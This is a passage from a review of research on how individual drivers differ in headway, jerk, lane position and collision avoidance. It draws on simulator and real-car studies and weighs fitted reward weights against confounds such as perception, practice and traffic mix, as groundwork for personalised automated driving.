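| One stretch | 16% |
| Eight stretches of one drive | 31% |
| Unlimited stretches of one drive | 36% |
| Two stretches from each of four drives | 53% |

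The last row is calculated as 16 / (16 + 29/4 + 55/8). Eight short stretches spread over four drives are therefore more informative about a person than an endless recording of one drive. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the 16% ranged from 9% to 37% when Chen and colleagues changed how they fitted the formula.

Personal settings also did little to improve prediction. Giving each driver their own desired headway reduced the error on unseen stretches by about 4%, and predictions improved for only 27 of 49 drivers.

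The participants typically completed all their drives within about 46 minutes, so a difference between people could also be a difference in mood that day. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people wearing headsets typically judge distances to be about three quarters of their true length. If some people misjudge distance more than others, part of the difference in headway comes from perception rather than preference.

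Differences between drivers accounted for a larger share of the variation in a test with real cars. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 109 runs in which 11 people followed an automated car that repeated the same programme of speeds. About 75% of the remaining variance was between drivers and 25% within them. The share between drivers may be higher because everyone faced almost the same situation each time. But the data come from one site and one pair of vehicles, and 11 people are too few to estimate the share precisely.

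Zhou and colleagues also found that the part of a driver's acceleration that the model could not explain persisted over time, with a correlation of 0.57 between values five seconds apart. Treating every video frame as a separate observation will therefore make differences between drivers appear statistically significant far too easily, so it is safer to treat each trip as one observation.

A single preferred headway may also be too simple to describe a driver. For all 11 drivers, the gap varied more from run to run at higher speeds. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), which also uses repeated observations of 11 drivers, found that the distribution of headways changes shape as speed increases and that unusually long headways become more common.

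Older studies of everyday driving support this. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average highway headway of 1.42 seconds and describes each driver by a full distribution of headways as well as an average. *Driver Characteristics Oriented Autonomous Longitudinal Driving System in Car-Following Situation* supports earlier suggestions that this distribution distinguishes drivers well. Two drivers who both average 1.4 seconds can differ greatly in how often their headway drops below one second.

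Some drivers are more consistent than others. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) measures how widely each driver's driving-style score varied when all of them drove the same vehicle. Most mild drivers had a narrow spread, and the four widest spreads were those of three normal drivers and one dynamic driver. Since less consistent choices lead to smaller fitted weights, a dynamic driver could appear to care less about every feature.

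### What the fitted weights show

Few studies have published enough to compare people's weights. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes how the weights varied between people in the experiment where Basu and colleagues added a road-edge feature. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, fitted each person's weights on distance from a path and heading error, but did not publish them. The table below includes the two headway studies for comparison.

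| Study | People | Source of data | Measure of variation | Varied most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and Sadigh | 10 | Choices between simulated drives | Plots of fitted weights | Collision avoidance, because of two people |
| *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* | 10 | Choices between simulated drives | One plot per feature for everyone | Lane centring and boundary distance |
| Menner and colleagues | 4 | Driving in a simulator | Fitted settings for each driver | Speed tolerance and sideways acceleration |
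| Ozkan and Ma | 2 | Car-following trajectories | Fitted weights for each driver | Difference from desired gap |
| Chen and colleagues | 63 | Driving in a simulator | Share of variance between people | Average headway, slightly ahead of travel time |
| Zhou and colleagues | 11 | Repeated runs in real cars | Share of variance between people | Only car-following studied |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 | Motorway recording | Example drivers only | Published no spread |
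| *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* | 15 | Choices between simulated drives | Best trajectory for each person | Published no spread |
| Basu and colleagues | 10 | Choices and reasons | None | Published no spread |
| Shehmar and colleagues | 10 | Driving in a simulator | None | Published no spread |
| *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* | 10 pairs | Driving small electric vehicles | Prediction of unseen pairs | Published no spread |
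| *The Reasonable Crowd* | 65 | Choices between videos | Agreement on each pair of videos | Published no individual weights |

Studies that published no spread can't support a ranking, even when the researchers describe some differences in words. The next table compares the four studies that give some indication of how fitted weights or settings differ. A dash means the study had no such feature or gave no usable comparison.

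| Feature | Bıyık and Sadigh | *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* | Menner and colleagues, highest divided by lowest | Ozkan and Ma, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | Similar | Wide variation | – | – |
| Boundary distance | – | Wide variation | – | – |
| Speed | Similar | Similar | 5.1 | 16% |
| Heading | Similar | – | – | – |
| Comfort | – | – | 4.9 (sideways acceleration) | 2% (acceleration) |
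| Headway or gap | – | – | 1.8 (safety time) | 18% |
| Collision avoidance | Two of ten differed | Similar | 2.3 (minimum distance) | – |

Menner and colleagues expressed the tolerance for missing the target speed as a variance, so the table gives the square root of that ratio for comparison with the others. Without the professionally trained test driver, speed goes from the most variable feature to the least, with ratios of 1.5 for speed, 1.7 for safety time, and 1.9 for both sideways acceleration and minimum distance.

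The small difference Ozkan and Ma found for headway excludes the differences they had already built into each driver's desired gap. In a later study of a single driver, Ozkan and colleagues set the target headway for each short stretch of driving to the driver's average over that stretch. With such a feature, someone who always keeps a one-second headway and someone who always keeps three seconds would both always be on target, so no weight could show the difference between them.

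Bıyık and Sadigh's speed feature rewards high speed, and the instructions in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* asked participants for efficient driving, so most people had reason to answer alike. Differences are more likely to show up in the speed people prefer. In the driving study in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), preferred speeds lay between 20 and 30 metres per second.

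*Driving Like Yourself* takes another approach, comparing different people's personalised models in identical scenes. On two routes, these models had similarity scores of 0.638 and 0.672 with each other, and 0.641 and 0.689 with the original, unpersonalised model. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models had learned personal habits. But random differences in training would produce the same pattern, since two models that each differ from the original in their own way end up less similar to each other than to the original. Training several models on the same person's data would show how much of the difference is random.

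### Close and jerky, or distant and smooth

Differences in comfort and headway are hard to separate. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017) found that people trade one against the other, even in a simulator where everyone had the same vehicle and driving context. Some follow closely with a lot of jerk, while others follow at a distance and drive smoothly. The researchers call these styles intensive and calm driving.

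Drivers who follow closely also have to brake and accelerate more. For example, two drivers travel at 20 metres per second, one 40 metres behind the car in front and the other 20 metres behind. The car in front slows to 17 metres per second for four seconds and then returns to 20. A follower who holds a constant speed gets 12 metres closer. The first driver's headway drops from 2 seconds to 1.4, which is still comfortable. The second driver's would drop from 1 second to 0.4, so that driver has to brake and then accelerate again.

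One driver may dislike jerk as much as another but care more about staying close to the car ahead. Sheng and colleagues report that the two drivers studied by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard differed in average acceleration and jerk. Those drivers may also have differed in following distance, not just in their taste for comfort. If a study reports large differences in both jerk and headway, both may reflect the same underlying difference between drivers.

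### Do people agree about lanes?

Lane weights were similar across people in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiment. People may agree about lane position, or they may only have had no good reason to leave the lane in the simulated scenes.

Suppose that leaving the lane centre reduces person A's reward by 1 unit and person B's by 2. The table shows how often each would choose to leave under the usual choice model, depending on how much reward the move otherwise adds or removes.

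| Scene | Other gain from leaving | A leaves | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, where leaving only adds steering | −3 | 2% | 1% |
| Balanced trade-off | 1.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Obstacle with an obvious way round | 6 | 99% | 98% |

B's lane weight is twice A's, but they behave differently only in the balanced scene. One answer in that scene is about 20 times as useful for telling them apart as one answer in either of the other scenes. People with different weights can therefore seem to agree when there is no reason to leave the lane or when the reason is overwhelming.

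In *The Reasonable Crowd*, all 14 people who saw one pair of videos preferred a car that went slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. This shows that people are willing to give up lane position for clearance, but not that they have the same lane weight. More than 90% of voters agreed on 45% of the dataset's 1,682 pairs, and the vote was 60–40 or closer on 11%. Differences in individual weights would show in those close votes, but the pooled answers hide them. The typical participant agreed with the crowd's ranking 84% of the time, and the disagreements could be personal taste or mistakes.

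*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* describes a more balanced conflict, in which slower traffic often prevented participants from having both their preferred speed and their preferred lane. Some preferred to keep their speed and others their lane. This suggests that the scenes in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiment gave people too little reason to leave their lane. However, the conflict was about which lane to drive in, and someone who changes lanes readily may still care a lot about staying in the middle of whichever lane they are in.

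The wide variation in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* is also evidence against general agreement. Some of it may reflect uncertainty about each person's weights, because lane centring and boundary distance overlap. Asking the same people twice about scenes with a balanced trade-off would show whether the differences between their lane weights are consistent.

There is even less evidence on how much the weight given to heading error varies between people. Shehmar and colleagues started from the idea that some drivers mainly limit their distance from the path and others their heading error. But they told participants to follow a set path, so even if the weights were published, they would partly measure how well each person could steer. Each participant drove two recorded runs, so a driver's first run could at least be compared with their second.

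### Differences in collision avoidance

Drivers who agree that crashes are bad can still differ in how likely they are to have one. Chen and colleagues counted 113 close conflicts with the vehicle ahead, excluding the areas just before merges, and 39 of the 63 drivers were involved in them. If everyone had the same risk and conflicts were independent, about 11 drivers would have had none. But 24 had none, so the conflicts were concentrated among fewer drivers than chance would suggest.

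This may not mean that some people care more about collisions than others. Several conflicts often happened in the same drive, so one bad drive could account for much of a person's total. About 50 conflicts involved contact in roughly 3,000 kilometres of driving, a far higher rate than on real roads. Some participants may have found the simulator harder to control.

People who choose differently between videos may not have different preferences. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, 29 of 34 people preferred a collision with a vehicle to one with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The researchers noted that the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, so the five who disagreed may not have recognised what they saw. The same doubt applies to the two unusual participants in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiment.

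### Traffic, experience and culture

The surrounding traffic can make the same person look more or less cautious. Chen and colleagues' participants spent 28% of their time behind cars at headways below 1.5 seconds, but only 13% of their time behind trucks. As the proportion of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%, short headways fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of all following time because people were behind trucks more often, not because they followed either kind of vehicle more carefully. A driver recorded on a freight route could therefore receive more cautious weights than the same driver on a commuter road. The direction of this effect may depend on the setting, since some earlier road studies found that people followed trucks more closely than cars.

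Headway also varies with road type. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* fits separate headway distributions for highways and local roads, which avoids mistaking differences between roads for differences between drivers.

The evidence on experience mostly concerns practice with a simulator. Chen and colleagues' participants shortened their average headway by 0.13 seconds with each drive, or about 0.4 seconds from the first to the fourth. If one group in an experiment had more practice than another, researchers could mistake the effect of practice for a difference in driving style. Shehmar and colleagues' participants had between one and seven years of driving experience, but nobody can check whether the newer drivers differed because the weights were not published.

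None of these experiments gave drivers from different countries the same task, so they can't separate culture from road rules and road design. *The Reasonable Crowd* accepted only people who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and Chen and colleagues recruited by inviting university students in Australia. A German driver who returns promptly to the right-hand lane may be following the law rather than having a stronger lane preference than an American driver.

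Much larger datasets with repeated recordings of the same drivers already exist. The one used in *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology* covers 3,542 drivers and more than 5.5 million trips at six sites in the United States, an average of about 1,550 trips per driver. It includes speed, acceleration, location and video of the road ahead. Researchers could split each driver's trips into two halves, fit weights to each half, and check whether the weights match for similar roads and traffic. Lane position would be harder to study than speed because researchers would probably have to extract it from the video.
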